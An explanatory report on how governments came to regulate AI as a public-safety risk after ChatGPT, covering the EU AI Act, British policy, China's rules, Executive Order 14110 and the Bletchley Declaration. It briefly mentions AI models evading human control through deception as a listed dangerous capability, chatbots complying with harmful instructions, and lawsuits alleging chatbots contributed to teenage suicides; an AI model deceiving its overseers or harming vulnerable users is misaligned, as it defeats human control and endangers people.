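# Why governments began regulating AI as a public-safety risk after 2022, and what they did

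## Chatbots in late 2022 and the rules that already existed

In the year after November 2022, several governments began to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible danger to public safety, one that might contribute to deaths, injuries or the failure of essential services on a large scale. Until then, most of them had treated AI as a source of economic growth that raised problems of privacy and discrimination. The change followed the American company OpenAI's release, on 30 November 2022, of ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions and requests in fluent prose. By the end of 2023, the US president had signed an executive order on AI, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on its risks, and EU negotiators had agreed on the outline of a comprehensive law. Each of these governments already had rules or plans for AI, but officials had mostly written them for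 tools that did particular jobs.

### Foundation models and chatbots

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a product through which a person exchanges messages with an AI model. Its underlying model is a foundation model, a term that *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced for models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Earlier AI was mostly narrow. *What is a foundation model?* (2023), an explainer from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives the example of a bank's model for predicting whether a loan applicant will default. The bank could not also use that model to chat with its customers.

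The foundation models behind chatbots are language models, which take in a string of words and return a probability for each possible next word. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This process sets the billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine the model's output. At that point it can continue a text but has few other uses. In post-training, developers adjust the weights so that the model gives good answers to requests and declines some harmful ones.

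OpenAI (2022) explained at the launch how it had carried out the second stage for ChatGPT. People wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model on them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to build a second model that scored answers, and it used the scores to adjust the chatbot further. The company had started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022, and used nearly the same methods as for an earlier model, InstructGPT. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers and sometimes complied with harmful instructions.

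Engineers do not specify in advance everything a foundation model can do. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, and it could take on a new task from a written description alone. According to Bommasani and colleagues, its developers had neither trained it specifically for this ability nor anticipated it. Bommasani and colleagues also pointed out that every product developers adapt from a foundation model inherits that model's flaws.

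Both properties cause problems for laws written sector by sector. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model that accepted images as well as text. Duolingo used it for language lessons, Khan Academy for a tutor called Khanmigo, Be My Eyes for an assistant to blind people, and Microsoft for its search chatbot. An education regulator might examine the tutor, and a consumer regulator the search chatbot, but a fault in GPT-4 could appear in all four products at once. The firms that built those products might not be able to repair it. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a company that uses a model through its developer's online interface can fine-tune it but cannot fundamentally change it. The developer is responsible for the fault but may not operate in the regulated sector.

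Writing rules for the model instead is not easy, because someone has to decide which models count. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper on the most capable models, suggests that a regulator could distinguish a foundation model from a narrow one by the breadth of its training data and the range of tasks it can serve. Data might count as broad if they bear on many economically or strategically useful tasks, as a large collection of web text would but weather records would not. A model that only generates music would serve too narrow a range of tasks to qualify. The paper concedes that breadth is hard to define precisely. Lawmakers also had a good reason to start from uses. As Bommasani and colleagues themselves state, the social effects of a specific system with specific users are easier to reason about than those of a model with any number of unforeseen applications.

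### How quickly ChatGPT spread

OpenAI offered ChatGPT free as a "research preview", and within five days it had more than a million registered users. The Swiss bank UBS put the number at 57 million by the end of December, a figure that ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT user base has grown faster than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) repeats. Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* that the bank estimated 100 million monthly users for January 2023, with about 13 million visitors a day. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years.

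The famous figure of 100 million monthly users is a UBS estimate based on web-traffic data. OpenAI's own data, which Chatterji and colleagues published later, count weekly users and pass 100 million only at the end of the first year. The two figures are compatible because many people who use a service in a given month do not use it every week. The weekly count rose to almost 350 million after two years and to more than 700 million by July 2025, close to a tenth of the world's adults, though some people hold more than one account. OpenAI announced more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026 in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*.

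### AI policy before November 2022

The European Union had gone furthest towards a general law. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU body that drafts legislation, published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), usually known as the draft AI Act. It sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Commission proposed to ban the first group, which included public authorities scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk uses, such as sifting job applications or marking exams, would remain lawful under strict conditions. The draft covered suppliers and users of AI systems in the EU wherever they were based. Arthur Cox's *The EU's new regulation on artificial intelligence* (2021), a law firm's briefing, gives the maximum fine as €30 million or 6% of annual turnover, whichever was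 higher. The Commission had commercial aims as well as safety ones, and the European Parliament's summary of the proposal lists legal certainty for investors and a single market for trustworthy AI among them.

The first article of the draft, in a version that the Council of the EU circulated for comment, provided for transparency rules on systems that interact with people. As a chatbot, ChatGPT would have had to do little more than tell users they were dealing with a machine. If an employer had used the same software to sift job applications, that use would have been high-risk. The draft classified systems by the purpose their supplier intended, but a foundation model has no single purpose. The Act that negotiators agreed on in December 2023 contains separate duties for such models.

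Britain, having left the EU, chose a lighter approach. In July 2022, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* proposed that existing regulators apply a common set of principles, with no new law or regulator. The principles would not have statutory force at first, and regulators would try guidance or voluntary measures before anything stricter. The department argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects depend on how it is applied, so government should regulate its uses rather than the technology itself. A year later, people who wanted rules for developers cited the same generality as a reason to regulate the models themselves.

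The department acknowledged weaknesses in this arrangement. Britain had no law written specifically for AI, only a "patchwork" of requirements built for other purposes, which overlapped in some places and left gaps in others. Regulators' powers also differed: the Information Commissioner could fine an organisation for breaking data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not issue fines under equality law. The department listed incentives for developers to prioritise safety and robustness as a possible gap. It nonetheless asked regulators to focus on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". Severe but as yet unobserved dangers from future models would have been hard to fit within that instruction. The government began to change course in 2023.

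China already had binding rules. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what people see online, took effect on 1 March 2022. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI policy*, they forbid companies to charge people different prices based on personal characteristics, promote addictive content or push fake news. They also require companies to protect minors, older people and workers, and to present information in line with "mainstream socialist values". The provisions covered algorithms that generate or synthesise content as well as those that rank it. A second set, on synthetic images, audio, video and text, followed at the end of 2022 and took effect in January 2023. It required labels on material that might mislead the public. These rules applied to a technique and not only to a sector, and in that respect they were closer to the problem of chatbots than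 the European draft was. They mainly aimed to control information and protect consumers, not to prevent large-scale physical harm.

In the United States, the federal government focused on competition with China. President Trump's Executive Order 13859 of February 2019 told agencies to prioritize AI research but allocated no money for it. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress and led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and advised caution about regulation. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made companies assess automated decisions for bias, was introduced in Congress in 2019 and again in 2022 but did not pass. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, was preparing a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it published in January 2023. Some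 states had acted on narrower matters, including California, which required certain automated accounts to disclose that they were not human.

The only forceful federal measure targeted China and placed no safety duty on American developers. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to the most advanced computing chips, which developers need in very large numbers to train the most capable models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, remarks that Washington was perhaps anticipating the release of ChatGPT. That explanation seems unnecessary, since the same history says the controls extended restrictions begun under the first Trump administration.

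Governments had considered warnings of AI catastrophe before ChatGPT and set them aside. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the subject. A House of Lords committee considered the prospect of superintelligent machines in 2018 and judged the real risks to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Boris Johnson, then prime minister, raised killer robots at the United Nations in 2019, but no policy followed at the time. Britain's National AI Strategy of 2021 proposed some work on catastrophic risks in a section near the end.

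### Laws, orders, declarations and promises

The measures of 2023 differed greatly in legal force, and news reports often failed to distinguish between them. A law creates duties that courts or a public authority can enforce, usually with penalties. Legislatures pass the most important laws, but ministries and agencies can also make binding rules under powers a legislature has given them, as the US Commerce Department did with the chip controls. A bill, or a proposal like the Commission's from 2021, binds nobody until the legislature adopts it, and even then its duties may begin years later. A white paper, in British usage, only sets out what a government intends to do.

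An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to the federal government. It can direct an agency to write guidance, test a system or use its existing powers. It can bind a private company only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president the authority. Soon after President Biden signed his order on AI in October 2023, experts told TIME that he had reached the limits of his powers and that more forceful regulation would need an act of Congress. A later president can also revoke an order with a signature, as President Trump did with Biden's in January 2025.

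A declaration is a joint statement in which governments record what they agree on and what they intend to do. Unlike a treaty, it is not binding under international law, so a government that ignores it faces political consequences at most. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law requires it to keep. The company can word it loosely or later withdraw it.

One of these instruments can become part of another. The British department pointed out in 2022 that technical standards often serve as "soft law" in codes of practice, and that a government can designate a standard so that following it helps a firm show that it complies with the law. A regulator may therefore later judge companies by a practice they first adopted by choice.

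### Main government steps, March to December 2023

Ritchie and colleagues and TIME describe most of the steps listed here.

- 29 March: The UK government publishes a white paper on AI regulation.
- 24 April: The UK government announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce.
- 7 June: Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces that Britain will host an AI safety summit.
- 14 June: The European Parliament adopts its negotiating position on the AI Act.
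- 13 July: China publishes interim measures on generative AI services.
- 21 July: The White House announces voluntary commitments by seven AI companies.
- 26 October: The UN Secretary-General announces the members of an advisory body on AI.
- 30 October: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- 30 October: The G7 countries publish a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
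- 1 November: At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU issue a declaration on AI safety.
- 1–2 November: The US and UK governments each announce an AI safety institute.
- 8 December: EU negotiators reach provisional agreement on the AI Act.

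## What counts as a risk to public safety

AI could endanger lives or essential services on a large scale through deliberate misuse, an accident or a loss of control. In a loss of control, a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily correct or stop it. Three texts from the second half of 2023 describe the models that might pose such a risk. They list similar dangers, but their descriptions would cover slightly different sets of models.

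### Three definitions from 2023

Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft published *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023. The paper defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. These risks are significant physical injury or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale. The paper gives four examples of dangerous capabilities a model might have: enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception.

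*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden issued on 30 October, defines a "dual-use foundation model". "Dual use" usually describes technology with both civilian and military applications. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in a wide range of contexts. GPT-3 would have met all these conditions, but the definition has a further one that is much harder to meet. The model must perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the search for software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

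The governments that met at Bletchley Park two days later used looser language. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they attributed the danger to "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or unintended problems of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The vagueness mattered less than it would in a law because nobody had to apply these words to a particular model.

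| | Frontier AI model (July 2023) | Dual-use foundation model (October 2023) | "Frontier" AI at Bletchley (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Possible | Actual, or within reach of an easy modification | Possible |
| Weapons | Biological, chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Biotechnology as a field of concern |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evasion of human control | Yes, by deception | Yes, by deception | Problems of control in general |
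| Disinformation | Yes | Not listed | A risk that frontier AI may amplify |
| Narrow models | Excluded | Excluded | Included where relevant |
| Safeguards | No provision | Do not exempt a model | No provision |

The first two definitions both use the word "could", but with different meanings. Anderljung and his co-authors chose it because they wanted developers to take precautions before anyone knew what a new model could do. They did not think any model in use in mid-2023 had reached the level of danger they described, and they accepted that their wording was too imprecise for regulation. In the order, "could" refers to what someone might get a model to do with a little extra work. A developer can test this by experiment, but only after the model exists.

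Under the order, a model counts as dual-use even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from exploiting its dangerous capabilities. A chatbot that reliably refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen would still qualify if the underlying model contained that knowledge. This makes sense because refusals come mostly from post-training, and anyone who holds the weights can remove them with further training.

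The other clear difference is that the governments at Bletchley included narrow systems with harmful capabilities, while Anderljung and his co-authors left narrow systems out of their definition. They argued that the builder of a narrow system can usually foresee the harm and that more targeted laws can deal with it. They made this choice even though they describe an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

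### Privacy, discrimination, copyright and jobs

Both government texts treat safety separately from other harms. Executive Order 14110 has eight guiding principles. The first covers safety and security, and later ones cover intellectual property, workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. The Bletchley Declaration has one paragraph on matters such as privacy, fairness and bias, and another on frontier models. The signatories still called the first group "critically important".

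*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and others, gives the best criterion for the division in an appendix. It proposes regulating only the development of models that could cause harms so serious that remedies after the event would not be enough. An applicant whom a hiring program rejects because of her race can sue, and a novelist can claim damages for copying, but a court cannot do much for the victims of an epidemic. The paper suggests that a regulator could also weigh the size and probability of the harm, perhaps on a scale like that of the UK's National Risk Register, though it says such estimates are likely to be difficult and contentious.

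Some cases are hard to classify under this criterion. A biased or faulty medical AI system can kill patients, which is a safety problem in the ordinary sense, although it may affect one hospital at a time. Job losses could be enormous and hard to reverse, but they would come from people using AI successfully and lawfully, and a laboratory test for dangerous capabilities would not reveal them. The order's definition also goes beyond death and injury because it includes "national economic security."

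### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The first major action by a European regulator against ChatGPT concerned privacy. On 20 March 2023 a data breach exposed some users' information, and ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four grounds for the order: OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, it had no legal basis for using the data in training, ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and nothing prevented children under 13 from using it. The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy.

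In its notice *ChatGPT*, of 12 April 2023, the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet most of its conditions. The company had to publish a clear notice about its use of data. Its legal basis for training had to be users' consent or "legitimate interest", which the GDPR recognises, instead of its contract with them. It also had to let people correct or erase false statements about themselves, object to the use of their data, and declare their age before using the service. It had to add a fuller system of age checks by September. Access resumed on 28 April, as Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*. According to DW, the Garante welcomed the service back "with enhanced transparency and rights for European users".

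In December 2024 Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). It also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. On 18 March 2026 a court of first instance, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company that handles data across EU borders normally answers to the regulator in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin-registered subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante adopted its decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then, but the judge disagreed. She did not examine OpenAI's other objections,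 so the court did not decide whether the company had broken privacy law.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, argues that this reasoning may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at the launch, since the Irish regulator had no connection with the company at the time. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) adds that the Garante had already removed the decision from its website.

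None of the Garante's grounds involved a danger to life or essential services, though its concern for children came closest. A regulator can thus have strong powers over a product for reasons unrelated to public safety. The case also complicates the criterion of remedies after the event, because fines are supposed to deal with privacy violations, and three years later there was no fine.

### Election deepfakes and self-harm

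Deepfakes, or realistic fabricated images, recordings or videos of people, are a harder case. One of the three lists of dangers includes disinformation, another omits it, and the third includes it only as an amplified risk. By early October 2026, Franz and Ridout had found large sums spent on AI-generated political ads in that year's American campaigns, and many of the ads did not disclose the use of AI (*We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, 2026). In a Utah Valley University study, deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as genuine material (KSL, *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*). Experts also worry that voters will begin to doubt authentic recordings (Walker, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, 2026).

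Foreign governments can use the same tools. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

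Elections are a key function of society, and a deception that stopped millions of people from voting might count as a public-safety risk. A fabricated advertisement in one Senate race falls far short of that, and of the capability Anderljung and his co-authors had in mind, which was persuasion tailored to individuals and produced with minimal human instruction. American states have mostly treated deepfakes as a matter of honest campaigning. According to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), 31 states had election-deepfake laws by June 2026. Twenty-eight of those states require disclosure, so a fabricated video can often stay in circulation if it is labeled. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit some deepfakes outright.

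Chatbots implicated in self-harm present the opposite difficulty, because people have died. In the United States, parents have sued Character.AI and OpenAI, alleging that chatbots contributed to their teenage children's suicides. The alleged cause is ordinary conversation, which requires no skill in biology or hacking, and the three definitions do not mention it. These deaths are irreversible, but no single case is large in scale. With more than a billion people using ChatGPT, though, even a very small rate of harm could add up to many deaths, and it seems arbitrary to call a danger a matter of public safety only when the deaths occur together. Governments regulate cars because of accidents that mostly kill a few people at a time. The narrower usage does have a practical justification, because the two kinds of danger require different precautions. A test for knowledge of pathogens will not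 show how a chatbot responds to a despairing teenager over several months.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics thought governments in 2023 were misjudging which AI risks counted as risks to public safety. In June of that year, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in a reply, *Big bang, low bar*. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or something comparable. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, made a similar case in *Scientific American*. Critics on their side of the debate often argue that speculation about future systems also suits technology companies, because it draws attention away from harms they could already be held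 accountable for.

The objection applies most directly to predictions of extinction. It is weaker against concern about a cyberattack on hospitals, which would count as a public-safety risk without threatening the human species. Still, officials have limited time and money, and it is reasonable to worry that they will spend both on the wrong problem.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The argument's first premise is that such talk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment and a larger role for technology executives in the debate. Its second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. The paper disputes both premises. It suggests that ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the alarm. But it grants that executives who resist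 regulation while promoting self-regulation could divert attention from current problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public's views. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. One group read five items about existential risks, another five about immediate harms, and a third five about benefits. A control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes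 were, and how large their impact would be.

Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The best evidence of reduced concern came from the second study, where the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. That result was not quite statistically significant after a statistical adjustment (p = 0.051), and there was no such fall in the larger third study. Participants in the third study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

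This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry that frightening headlines use up. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because reading five headlines doesn't require a person to choose which bill to debate or which research to fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, draws the same distinction and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

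Those who want action on severe risks usually reply that one policy can address both these and current harms. Anderljung and his co-authors wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, and that versions of their proposed safety standards could apply to those systems too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further, arguing that the social and political damage AI already does can make other catastrophes more likely or worse. Red-team testing, in which people try to make a system behave harmfully, serves both purposes. Executive Order 14110 lists discriminatory outputs among the flaws testers should look for, along with opportunities for misuse.

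In the same document, Biden placed new reporting duties on the developers of the most powerful models but relied heavily on existing law for consumer protection and civil rights. That division is sensible if existing laws adequately protect consumers and civil rights, because they largely didn't cover severe risks from new models. People who already thought those laws too weak to protect them from AI had more reason to feel that the government was focusing on other risks.

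## How concern about chatbots reached governments in 2023

In March 2023 the British government still thought it too early to write rules for foundation models. By mid-June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced an international summit on AI safety and spoken to a London audience about the technology's "most extreme risks". American officials took up the subject over the same weeks. A small group, mainly AI researchers and the heads of a few companies, had persuaded governments that ChatGPT might be an early sign of something dangerous.

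### Two open letters and a resignation

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols that outsiders could audit. Other AI research could continue.

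The signatories also wanted new regulators dedicated to AI, official tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. Their reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". They quoted OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had arrived.

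The institute counts 31,810 signatures on the letter. Well-known signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and British computer scientist Stuart Russell. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, also signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the research institute he founded. No major developer announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, later that year. On 17 April, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in the House of Commons and argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems were safe, Ritchie and colleagues report.

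At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google, where he had worked for a decade, so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. In 2012 his team at the University of Toronto had built an image-recognition program that far outperformed its competitors and convinced many researchers that deep learning, the approach behind today's chatbots, was promising. He now said he had some regrets about his life's work. Because he had just left his job, critics had a harder time accusing him than a company head of exaggerating AI's power to sell it.

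The second letter, published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety on 30 May, was a single sentence declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and professors at Chinese universities also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

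The statement did not call for a pause or any particular law, so people who disagreed about policy could all sign it. The range of signatories was good evidence that fear of extreme risk had spread well beyond a few outsiders. But the signatories gave no argument or estimate, so the statement did little to establish how large the risk was. They also proposed no specific action for ministers who took the warning seriously.

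### Company heads in Washington

American officials had begun meeting the companies several weeks earlier. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and other senior officials met Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden joined them briefly and told the companies that they had a fundamental responsibility to make sure their products were safe before release. In its account of the meeting, the White House (2023) listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but did not mention extinction.

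On 16 May Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a new federal agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of developers that failed to meet safety standards. Senators were used to hearing companies argue against regulation. According to Verdict (2023), a business technology publication, Altman warned of "significant harm to the world", and Senator Dick Durbin called the hearing "historic".

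The following week, Altman said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned law. He considered the current draft "over-regulating". Members of the European Parliament objected, and on 26 May he said that the company had no plans to leave. His support for regulation and his criticism of the EU draft are consistent if he wanted rules for future, more powerful models and disliked the duties that European lawmakers were considering for existing ones. One would also expect both positions from an executive who hoped to influence the rules in the United States and Europe.

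Much of the contact took place in private. According to a *New York Times* report that the Deccan Herald republished in December 2023, Altman met more than 100 members of Congress in the first half of the year, and more than 50 lawmakers attended a dinner with him in May. Representative Ted Lieu, who hosted the dinner, explained, "We're not experts." Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had given tutorials on AI in Washington for years, usually to a handful of congressional aides. After ChatGPT became popular, lawmakers themselves began attending, and the rooms were full.

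### Britain's change of course

Sunak's government published its white paper on 29 March, the day Bengio signed the pause letter, so the white paper could not have been a response to the letter. The government kept its 2022 policy of having existing regulators deal with uses of AI. It promised to consider carefully how foundation models fitted into this arrangement, but decided that "it would be premature to take specific regulatory action". It thought that acting early risked stifling innovation and discouraging people from adopting AI. In a foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote of making Britain "an AI superpower".

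The Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April with £100 million, initially had much the same purpose. Ministers wanted it to secure "sovereign capabilities", meaning that Britain would not depend entirely on foreign models, and to encourage wide use of safe and reliable AI. They modelled it on the taskforce that had bought the country's COVID-19 vaccines. The government also hoped to become a "global standard bearer" for AI safety, but most of the announcement concerned growth and adoption.

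On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at 10 Downing Street. Their joint statement that day, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), says that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats" and that the taskforce would work on approaches to AI safety. The government had not abandoned its earlier policy, and the statement also defends the white paper as a deliberately "agile" response.

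TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, based partly on two people with knowledge of the meeting. After polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the dangers and why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit in November, and each agreed to let the taskforce test new models before release.

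The declaration in this account sounds like the extinction statement, but the Center for AI Safety published that statement six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it in advance, or TIME's informants may have confused two conversations. In any case, the joint statement shows that he and the executives were already discussing existential threats on 24 May, so the publication of the extinction statement cannot have introduced him to the subject. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as in "a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit in June, and mentions the extinction statement as the background. The extinction statement may well have added to the pressure.

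It is also unclear whose idea the summit was. In TIME's account, Sunak issued the invitation. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three executives argued in May that Britain could lead an international summit on AI governance. The official statement does not mention a summit. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI.

Two days after the Downing Street meeting, Sunak met Pichai, the head of Google's parent company. The UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) records that they discussed growth in the industry and Britain's position as "a science and technology superpower". Sunak continued to pursue safety alongside growth. He announced the summit on 7 June, and in a speech the following week he said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about its dangers and that leading on AI meant leading on its safety.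 He wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". He also announced that the three companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models.

His choice of Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce was more revealing than the speech. Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, had signed the pause letter and had written in the *Financial Times* that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". Ministers had set up the taskforce largely to promote foundation models, but within about three months it was preparing to look for dangers in them. The government later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

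British law did not change. In July Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee, dismissed the white paper's approach as "toothless exhortation". Just before the summit Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and he asked how it could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Labour, then in opposition, called for binding requirements. It won the July 2024 election after promising to introduce them for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but a year later it had not done so. ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it changed what the British government studied, whom it hired and what it discussed with other countries, but did not lead it to regulate developers.

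### Did ChatGPT cause the regulation?

A comparison of four governments shows that fear of ChatGPT led to some of the measures they took on AI in 2023, but not all of them. It is commonly given as the reason governments began regulating AI that year. TIME gave a version of this account at the end of the year, writing that rapid progress in AI and "dire warnings from its creators" had provoked a reaction in capitals around the world.

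| Government | Policy before ChatGPT | Main change in 2023 | New binding duties on developers by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Draft AI Act, April 2021 | Parliament and governments negotiate duties for general-purpose models | None in force |
| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | Interim measures on generative AI services | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Existing regulators apply common principles | Summit, and a taskforce working on safety | None |
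| United States | Chip export controls, voluntary framework in preparation | Executive Order 14110 | Reporting duties for the most powerful models |

ChatGPT cannot have prompted the EU and China to start regulating AI, because both began before its release. The EU had begun by mid-2018, when 52 academics, computer scientists and lawyers met in a Brussels hotel to advise officials. They recognised gaps in existing law, and the following year they recommended more oversight. In 2020 policymakers decided to regulate how people used AI, and the Commission published its draft law in 2021. China's algorithm rules took effect nine months before ChatGPT's release.

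ChatGPT may have changed the content of the European law. The 2021 draft did not mention the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Russell, who advised the Commission, had sent back 20 pages of comments on a draft, partly because its list of high-risk uses left out most AI systems. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, said that ChatGPT had revealed a "blind spot", according to the Deccan Herald article. Yet he had argued before its release that the law must cover general-purpose models, and national governments had just agreed to regulate them when ChatGPT appeared. Some duties for these models might therefore have entered the Act anyway. ChatGPT made the question urgent and much more contentious, and by autumn 2023 France, Germany and Italy were opposing strict rules to protect their own start-ups.

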